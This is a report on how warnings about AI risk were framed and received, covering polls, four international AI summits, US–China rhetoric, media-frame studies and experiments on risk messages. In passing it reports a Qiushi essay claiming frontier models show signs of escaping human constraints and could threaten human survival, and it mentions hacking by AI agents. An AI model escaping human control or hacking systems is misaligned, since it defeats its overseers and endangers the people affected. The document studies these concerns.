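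Others feared that companies wanted only regulation that suited them. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* describes how Altman suggested at White House meetings that the government license those it trusts to train AI models. Large companies can get a licence more easily than small ones. Mostaque, who had signed both warnings, called licences "a kinda moat".

These complaints are in tension, since one is that the warnings weaken the case for regulation and the other is that they lead to burdensome regulation. Both could be right if governments licensed the most powerful models and left present uses alone, but a critic would need separate evidence for each. The charge also fits some signatories badly, since Hinton had left Google and many others were academics with no company to promote. Bristow and colleagues argue that even sincere academics can promote corporate interests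 without meaning to. That is plausible, but the charge is then about effects rather than motives, and listing possible benefits does not show that any company received them.

### Price's reply

Price, who had published an earlier version of the reply with Matthew Connelly in July 2023, accused the editors of forgetting a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

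Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to how much risk from AI is acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. Price treats that as the most risk that would be acceptable if the whole species were at stake. Someone who wants to dismiss the risk from AI therefore has to be almost certain, while someone who wants to take it seriously has to show only that it is not negligible.

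A natural objection is that the rule would forbid nearly everything. Suppose it allowed the same expected loss of life in each case. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. With eight billion people at stake, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 114 trillion to keep to that figure, and nobody could show that any new technology meets that standard. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that it doesn't apply here because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. This reply depends on informal estimates. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either.

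The *Challenger* comparison is weaker on conflicts of interest, the point that matters most to the critics. Price advises decision-makers to listen to the experts and to be suspicious of people whose interests lead them to dismiss the warning. In 1986 the engineers who gave the warning were not the managers who wanted to launch, whereas Altman and Hassabis were warning about a technology that their own companies were racing to build. A reader who follows Price's advice therefore has some reason to discount their warnings, though not Hinton's or Bengio's.

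The editors and Price are also partly answering different questions. Price makes a good case that it was reckless to call the concerns "fearmongering" without the expertise to rule them out. But a risk can be worth taking seriously even if a company benefits from talking about it. Price recommends working on immediate and long-term risks together. Experiments can test whether talk about one draws attention from the other, as Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

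### Agreeing with a warning when asked

The Center for AI Safety said its statement affirmed growing public sentiment, and its press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future. The poll predates the statement, so it cannot show that the statement had any effect. It is also weak evidence of salience, and a poll that read people the statement and asked whether they agreed would be weak evidence too.

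Such a poll has the same weakness as the usual questions about concern, and the statement's wording makes it even easier to agree. The statement uses one side's language and does not mention a tax, a delayed medicine or a lost job. It also calls only for "a" global priority, so respondents don't have to say what should get less attention.

Vardi signed a letter in public while rejecting almost every line of it, and a "yes" in a survey tells us even less about a person's priorities than a signature does. A majority for the statement would therefore be compatible with Gallup's 1% in 2026.

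### The jump in concern in 2023

Pew Research Center (2023) asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The first two rounds of the survey gave almost the same result, the third gave a very different one, and little has changed since (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Dates of survey | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
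|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 14 points over an interval that included both warnings, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from that of other events in the same period, which lasted more than seven months. Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023) noted that the December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, so most of the chatbot's spread came after that survey. The interval also included the release of GPT-4, the contest between Microsoft and Google to put chatbots into their search engines, and a widely reported Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million jobs.

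The causes also depend on each other. The Future of Life Institute wrote its letter in response to the race between labs and used GPT-4 as the threshold for the pause. Without the new products there might have been no letter, and people who had never seen a chatbot might have ignored such a letter. To isolate the letters' effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after each letter, and preferably to compare people who had heard of it with similar people who had not.

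The question's wording is another reason for caution, because it asks about AI in daily life rather than extinction. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 53% of respondents in the August 2023 survey said AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private. Someone with that worry could switch to answering "more concerned" without having heard of either warning.

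Much of the shift was also among people who already had some concern. Between the two surveys, the "equally" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five. The combined share of the "equally" and "more concerned" groups rose from 84% to 88%. These net changes do not track individuals, but they suggest that in 2023 many ambivalent people became more concerned than excited, and that fewer enthusiasts became alarmed.

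Pew found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% between December 2022 and August 2023. In December, concern was lower in this group (31%) than among those who had heard only a little (39%). If 7% of adults had moved from the second group to the first and adopted its level of concern, national concern would have fallen by about half a point. Instead, concern rose within both groups, by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. What people were hearing, or seeing for themselves, had probably changed. The categories are crude, though, and "a lot" may have meant much more in August than it had in December.

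### The flat line afterwards

Since 2023 the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so these small changes may be only sampling error. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had heard at least a little about AI rose from 85% in December 2022 to 89% in August 2023 and 95% by June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

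Between the first two of these readings, concern rose by 14 points and awareness by 4, or 3.5 points of concern for each point of awareness. At that rate, the further six-point rise in awareness would have added 21 points and taken concern to 73% by 2025, but the actual figure was 50%. A curve that levels off would fit better than a straight line, but an analyst could only have known where to level it off after seeing the 2025 result.

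On this measure, three more years of argument about AI produced no net increase in concern, which also counts against the idea that each warning makes the public a little more worried. Concern did not fall back to its old level either, as we might expect if two letters had caused a brief scare. The more natural explanation is that people reacted to something that arrived in 2023 and stayed, such as the products themselves, although later warnings may have helped to keep concern up.

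Some groups changed their views even though the average stayed flat. Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions after 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026), and young adults kept growing more worried (Pew Research Center, *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*, 2026). The question also offers only three answers and doesn't measure intensity, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

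## How governments moved from safety to opportunity and competition

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly moved after August 2023, but governments changed how they talked about AI. Four international summits between November 2023 and February 2026 give the clearest record of this change, because each host had to choose a name and a theme and find wording that other governments would accept.

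### Four summits

Britain held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the extinction statement. In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British government said the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

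The Bletchley Declaration's first sentence is about AI's "enormous global opportunities", and later passages cover bias, privacy and the value of "pro-innovation" rules. Its warnings did not go as far as the extinction statement. Still, the only agenda the governments set themselves was about frontier risk. They also said they expected to hold more "AI Safety Summits", but none of the next three hosts used that name.

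South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In his opening remarks, President Yoon Suk-yeol stressed cooperation between governments, companies, academics and civil society, the Korean outlet Asiae (2024) reported. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They still supported AI safety institutes and noted safety commitments by frontier companies, but they no longer used the word "catastrophic". Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, but China did not. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union backed a separate ministerial statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

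In May 2024, the Seoul leaders also said they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. This was eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so his administration cannot be the reason "safety" disappeared from the name.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France organised the programme around public-interest AI, work, culture and innovation, trust, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron promoted France as a place to build AI and announced €109 billion of investment. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said governments should not dismiss every safety concern, but when a large established company asks for safety rules, they should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics of the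 2023 warnings had made the same charge, mostly to argue for stricter rules on present uses of AI, whereas Vance used it to argue for fewer rules.

Vance also warned other countries against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes", which he said never pay off in the long run. Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*, a Slovak news report, says a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China attached great importance to AI safety and objected to drawing ideological boundaries.

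China signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance thought governments were too worried about risk. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security, so its refusal was not a rejection of safety.

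India hosted the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. It named the meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave it the themes of people, planet and progress. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told delegates that India saw fortune and the future in AI, not fear. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working themes. The United States and China endorsed the closing declaration, which relied on voluntary measures.

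| Summit | Official name | Joint text | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Signed by 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | The main subject, with a warning of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' text signed by 10 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | One of three related goals |
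| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Signed by China but not by the US or Britain | One aim among several, including access, jobs and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Endorsed by the US and China | One of seven themes |

The table is limited evidence that governments lost interest in safety, because each summit had a different host with different interests. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. A summit in India in 2023 might also have been about development. Governments that appear more than once provide stronger evidence. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden and refused in Paris under President Trump. Britain hosted the first summit under a Conservative government and declined to sign in Paris under a Labour one. Voters had replaced both governments by then, so the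 different decisions do not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the government called it the first in the world and said its job was to build the public sector's ability to test AI systems and research their safety. The United States soon set up its own institute in the Commerce Department.

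In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The center would continue to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, mainly through voluntary agreements with companies. It would also resist what the Commerce Department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

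Both governments kept testing for dangerous capabilities after the name changes, but they dropped or played down a group of immediate harms, above all bias.AI safety therefore did not rise or fall as a single cause. Officials kept the parts that they could describe as national security, including some of the risks that had alarmed the governments at Bletchley, and gave up much of what critics of the extinction warnings had wanted them to concentrate on.

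### The race in the American plan

The Trump administration made competition its main frame in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan's opening describes a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race. The administration argues that the race matters because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages.

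This competition frame has all of Entman's elements. The problem is that a rival, chiefly China, could get ahead. The causes include regulation at home and shortages of energy and data centres, and the judgement is that the United States and its allies have to win. The remedies fall under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. They include lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on the advanced chips that China can buy.

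The plan also contains safety measures, though usually under other names. It recommends research into how models work and how to control them, and calls for the renamed center to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. The administration therefore acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, but it presented the danger mainly as something an adversary might exploit, which makes slowing down look risky too.

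Companies that want cheap electricity and few rules benefit when AI is described as a race, even if the people describing it that way are sincere, just as they may benefit from warnings that make their products sound powerful. The claim that there is a close race is easier to check than a forecast of extinction, since outsiders can at least compare Chinese and American models on the same tests. But the argument for speed depends on a claim that is harder to check, that a lead of a few months would bring lasting dominance.

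### China's two messages

In September 2026, several American researchers warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Chinese state media reported these warnings. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of a Global Times report of 10 September that covered warnings from three researchers at Anthropic.

China's official tone hardened after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September arguing for a global slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation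 and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also cut off China's access to computing power.

Guo was objecting at least partly to the chip restrictions, not denying that AI is dangerous. A day later he called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Chinese authorities had just published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends ways to manage them.

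Chinese officials emphasised different dangers from the American researchers. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes an essay of 13 September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability. Cyberthreats came second, and he did not mention extinction. KPBS (2026) reported in a later version of the story that Chen also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

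*China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, published in the state-run Global Times, accepts that the risks are real, but accuses leading American companies of invoking them to keep competitors out, and "certain forces in Washington" of invoking them to justify export controls. The first accusation is close to what Vance had said in Paris.

Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid growth in AI's abilities, they might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

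The warning is one sentence in a long list of risks, after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a war. Qing Yuan argues that no country can manage such risks alone, then criticises "individual countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. The proposed remedies are shared technology for detecting risks, red lines that keep AI under human control, help for developing countries, and a larger role for the United Nations and for a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. Qing Yuan says countries should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and does not call for them to slow down AI development.

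Amodei and Qing Yuan both warned of catastrophe and asked for international cooperation, but each paired the warning with policies that would favour their own country. Amodei wanted to keep the chip restrictions, and Qing Yuan wanted to end them. Readers can accept either warning without accepting the policies proposed with it.

It is unclear how much the essay reveals about Chinese policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also notes that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The warning was deliberate, however. On 27 November, Qiushi's website (求是网) republished the part of the essay that contains it in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), omitting the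 remedies but linking to the full text. By then Trump had met President Xi Jinping and announced that the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI, so leaders who had spent the year talking about competition were also willing to talk about shared danger.

### How common the race frame was in the news

Journalists were describing AI as a race long before the Action Plan. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), the CSET study whose four frames appeared earlier, searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI.

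The study identified each frame from a list of words and phrases. For AI Competition, it searched for terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. An article counted towards Killer Robots if it mentioned AI along with terms such as "autonomous weapons", "human control" or "existential risk". The list for World Without Work included phrases such as "mass joblessness", and the list for Economic Gold Rush included phrases such as "golden opportunity".

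| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Peak year, by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The peak years depend on measuring frames as a share of all AI articles. AI Competition's share peaked in 2015, but the frame had 728 uses in 2020, more than two-fifths of its nine-year total. Its share was lower in 2020 because coverage of AI had grown so much. If 728 uses made up 1.3% of AI articles that year, there were about 56,000 such articles, nearly half of all those in the study. A reader in 2020 could therefore have come across the race frame more often than in 2015, even though it made up a smaller share of AI coverage.

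The peak for Killer Robots coincided with a publicity drive by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which may have caused it. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the later rise of Economic Gold Rush reflects the growing commercial use of AI.

The count for AI Competition probably overstates how much journalists wrote about a race between countries. The frame includes rivalry between companies, and its largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30%. Many of these articles may just be claiming that a company is ahead of its competitors. A search for "competition" close to "AI" could also pick up articles about programming contests.

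The study also lacks a separate category for extinction warnings, because "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" were among the search terms for Killer Robots. The study period ends two years before ChatGPT's release.

### Which risks the news covers, by country and politics

More recent research covers the years after ChatGPT but measures something different. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, excluding press-release services. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the negative effects of AI that each article described, and sorted these into seven categories. The final sample contained 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm.

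Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of these articles in South Africa and 37.3% in the United States, but only 25.1% in Israel. Malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. These moderate differences could come partly from the sample, because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

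Within the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning ones. They also covered discrimination and toxic content more (36.1% against 24.9%). Right-leaning outlets described chatbots that were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, so readers worried about "AI bias" could want opposite corrections.

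A companion study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), had a category for existential risk. Across 27 countries, 7.24% of articles that described a harm included an existential one, compared with 50.6% for societal harms, which include job losses and political deception. Other harms therefore still dominated this kind of coverage after two years of extinction warnings. The existential share was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. GPT-4o was less accurate on this study's categories, so this small gap is less certain than the large one between existential and societal harms.

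Neither study measured the race frame, because the harms they counted did not include losing a race. Both also stop before the Paris summit, so they cannot show whether journalists followed governments from safety to competition in 2025.

### Did the public take up the race frame?

In two American polls, most respondents put AI safety ahead of competition with other countries. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, about eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the country, while about two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly,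 and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

These questions are better evidence of priorities than a question about worry alone, because respondents have to give something up. Few respondents chose the administration's side in either poll, so most Americans had probably not adopted its view.

Still, forcing people to choose affects the result. Many people presumably want AI that is both safe and American, and neither question seems to have let them say so. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 put safety first no matter what, 20 put staying ahead first, and 50 want both but lean slightly towards safety. A question with two options would show an 80–20 majority for safety. If the question also offered "both equally", the same people with the same opinions could split 30–20, with the other 50 choosing the new option.

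The wording may also have increased support for safety. Hardly anyone favours developing AI unsafely or irresponsibly, and neither question mentioned a downside to caution. More people might have chosen competition if the pollster had said that a careful approach would let China take the lead, and fewer might have if the question had mentioned that staying ahead meant a greater chance of a serious accident.

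The Reuters/Ipsos poll also asked about slowing down AI development, which 55% called a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The other 32% were unsure or did not answer, compared with only 4% when the choice was between safety and staying ahead, which suggests that a forced choice can hide a lot of uncertainty. Since 73% chose safety, at least 18% of the sample must have put safety first without calling a slowdown a good thing. Some of them may think that companies can be careful without slowing down, and others may not have thought about it.

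The direction of public opinion seems more reliable than the size of the majority. About 81% of people who took a side on the slowdown were in favour, slightly more than the 76% who chose safety among those who took a side on the other question. Allowing respondents to express doubt therefore reduced the majority but did not reverse it.

Voters also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Most voters would have agreed with a politician who promised careful development, but no single overseer had close to majority support.

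We can't tell from these polls whether the race frame had any effect, because nobody appears to have asked either question in the same words before 2025. Without the government's message, support for competition might have been 10% or 30%. The small difference between the two results means little, because Fox News surveyed registered voters, Reuters/Ipsos surveyed all adults, and the wording differed.

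In the Fox News poll, Republicans, conservatives, men and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to support forging ahead with AI, though most people in each of these groups still wanted a careful approach. Republicans may have been following their party's leaders, who by then had spent most of a year describing AI as a race, or they may already have been more wary of regulation and of China.

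## Experiments on AI risk messages: what changes after people read or hear them

Experiments can show whether a message changed people's minds, which opinion polls alone rarely do. Researchers decide at random who sees the message. If the groups are large enough, they should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers is probably due to the message. Several teams have tested warnings about AI this way. Others have surveyed an audience before and after a talk, or asked people which of several messages they find most compelling. Those methods are cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret.

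### Extinction headlines and the distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement relied on it, usually without evidence about how readers respond. Hoes and Gilardi tested it between February and June 2024 in three online experiments, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

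Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

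Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked only how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it (the "capability" question). They came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately whether the problem would occur within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). They used all three questions in the third study.

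The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, a modest change equivalent to one participant in four moving up by one point. The third study also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the average rose by 0.31. A shift as large, relative to the scale, as the one on the five-point scale would have been about 0.56. The 0.31 rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

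That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, which they had preregistered, or recorded before collecting the data. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. If none of the headlines had any effect, about three of the 69 tests would still fall below 0.05 by chance. Adjusting the P values allows for this by holding each result to a stricter standard.

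The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
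| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those increases is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, just misses the usual cutoff for significance and is the only result here that supports the distraction hypothesis. The fall did not recur in the third study, where the rating rose by 0.11. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way for that rise, so a fall as large as 0.42 would fit the third study's data badly.

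The third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A small distraction effect could therefore still exist in Britain, or among people who think about only one harm at a time. But anyone claiming such an effect would need new evidence, and the other results lean in the opposite direction.

Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, which is strange if they were taking human extinction literally. Some may have been reporting a general sense that AI is serious, in which case we shouldn't read much into the exact scores.

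For individuals, then, worrying more about one danger of AI does not mean worrying less about the others. A headline about one danger may even make the technology seem more threatening in general. But this finding is about worry, while "distraction" suggests attention. The questionnaire named the immediate harms, so participants had no chance to forget them. A closer test of distraction would ask people to list the main problems with AI in their own words, or let them choose which of several articles to read next.

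### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Institutions have a fixed amount of space, money or time to divide among AI issues. If a newspaper has room for ten AI stories a week and gives three to extinction, it has seven left for everything else. A foundation can spend each dollar only once, and a parliamentary committee that uses its hearing to discuss loss of control can't use that time for facial recognition. The distraction hypothesis could therefore be true of newspapers, foundations and committees even if every reader in an experiment stayed just as worried about bias.

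The evidence so far gives little support to the hypothesis that existential risks displace other AI harms in news coverage. Existential harms appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues analysed from 27 countries, so they cannot have displaced much by late 2024. The effect on funding and legislation is harder to judge. A law written to prevent catastrophe might require audits that also catch discrimination, or legislators might feel that they had dealt with AI and move on.

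The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has publicly withdrawn it. He thinks the feared distraction has not happened, either in individual opinion or in the coalitions that lobby for policy. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on existential safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, despite being reluctant to cooperate. This is an informed judgement, but nobody has yet backed it with a count of laws or grants.

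The complaint was made again in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own systems could endanger humanity. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that people were talking about existential risk again "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Shoker's main example was military AI, which is already used to kill people. Shoker also argued that companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance, warfare or hacking by their own systems.

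Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot refute Shoker's claim, because it is about what companies and reporters choose to talk about. Testing it would require counting stories on military AI and surveillance before and after the warnings, and comparing the change with normal variation in coverage. The two kinds of risk also don't always compete for attention. Shoker lists hacking by AI agents among the neglected subjects, and campaigners have since used one such incident to make catastrophe seem more plausible.

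### Longer warnings

Five headlines are not much to read, but earlier researchers had used even less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single sentences and pictures in a national online survey. One sentence suggested that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and the other suggested that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the positive one and 55% among those who read the negative one.

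A full article had a larger effect in an American experiment in May 2024. Researchers gave 877 people a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI and 829 others a matching article on its benefits. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how future advances in AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. Readers of the risk article were 0.80 points more negative than the control group, and readers of the benefits article were 0.40 points more positive.

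The articles had less influence on what people wanted the government to do. The risk article raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on their expectations, and the benefits article had no significant effect. People may already have thought regulation was important, which would leave the risk article little room to persuade them. People may also become more pessimistic about a technology without concluding that government is the solution.

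These figures may not apply directly to extinction warnings, because the risk article was mostly about ordinary matters such as errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The figures are also less reliable because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this removed careless participants only from the other groups and weakened the protection that random assignment gives against differences between groups.

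Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used published texts about catastrophe, but they mainly tested anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model thinks or makes decisions. Critics worry that such wording misleads the public about what AI can do. In the main experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. The wording made little difference to their views.

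Another 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and 37 times more probable if confidence in safety testing had changed than if it had not.

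The packet did not change every belief, even though it was far longer than a headline. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it changed beliefs about humans losing control of AI, a central fear in warnings of this kind. The data suggested no change in beliefs about whether AI would replace human workers, experts and personal contact. Hoes and Gilardi detected a shift in beliefs about catastrophe using groups many times larger, so the packet may have had an effect that a study of 97 people was too small to detect.

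The result on safety testing is also less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, and a tougher second set could have lowered the average by itself. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they repeated that question word for word. For this part of the study, they relied on each reader's change between the two surveys, though they could also have compared the Doomsday readers with people who read neutral texts.

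### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes, presenting the argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

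The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. In this group, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

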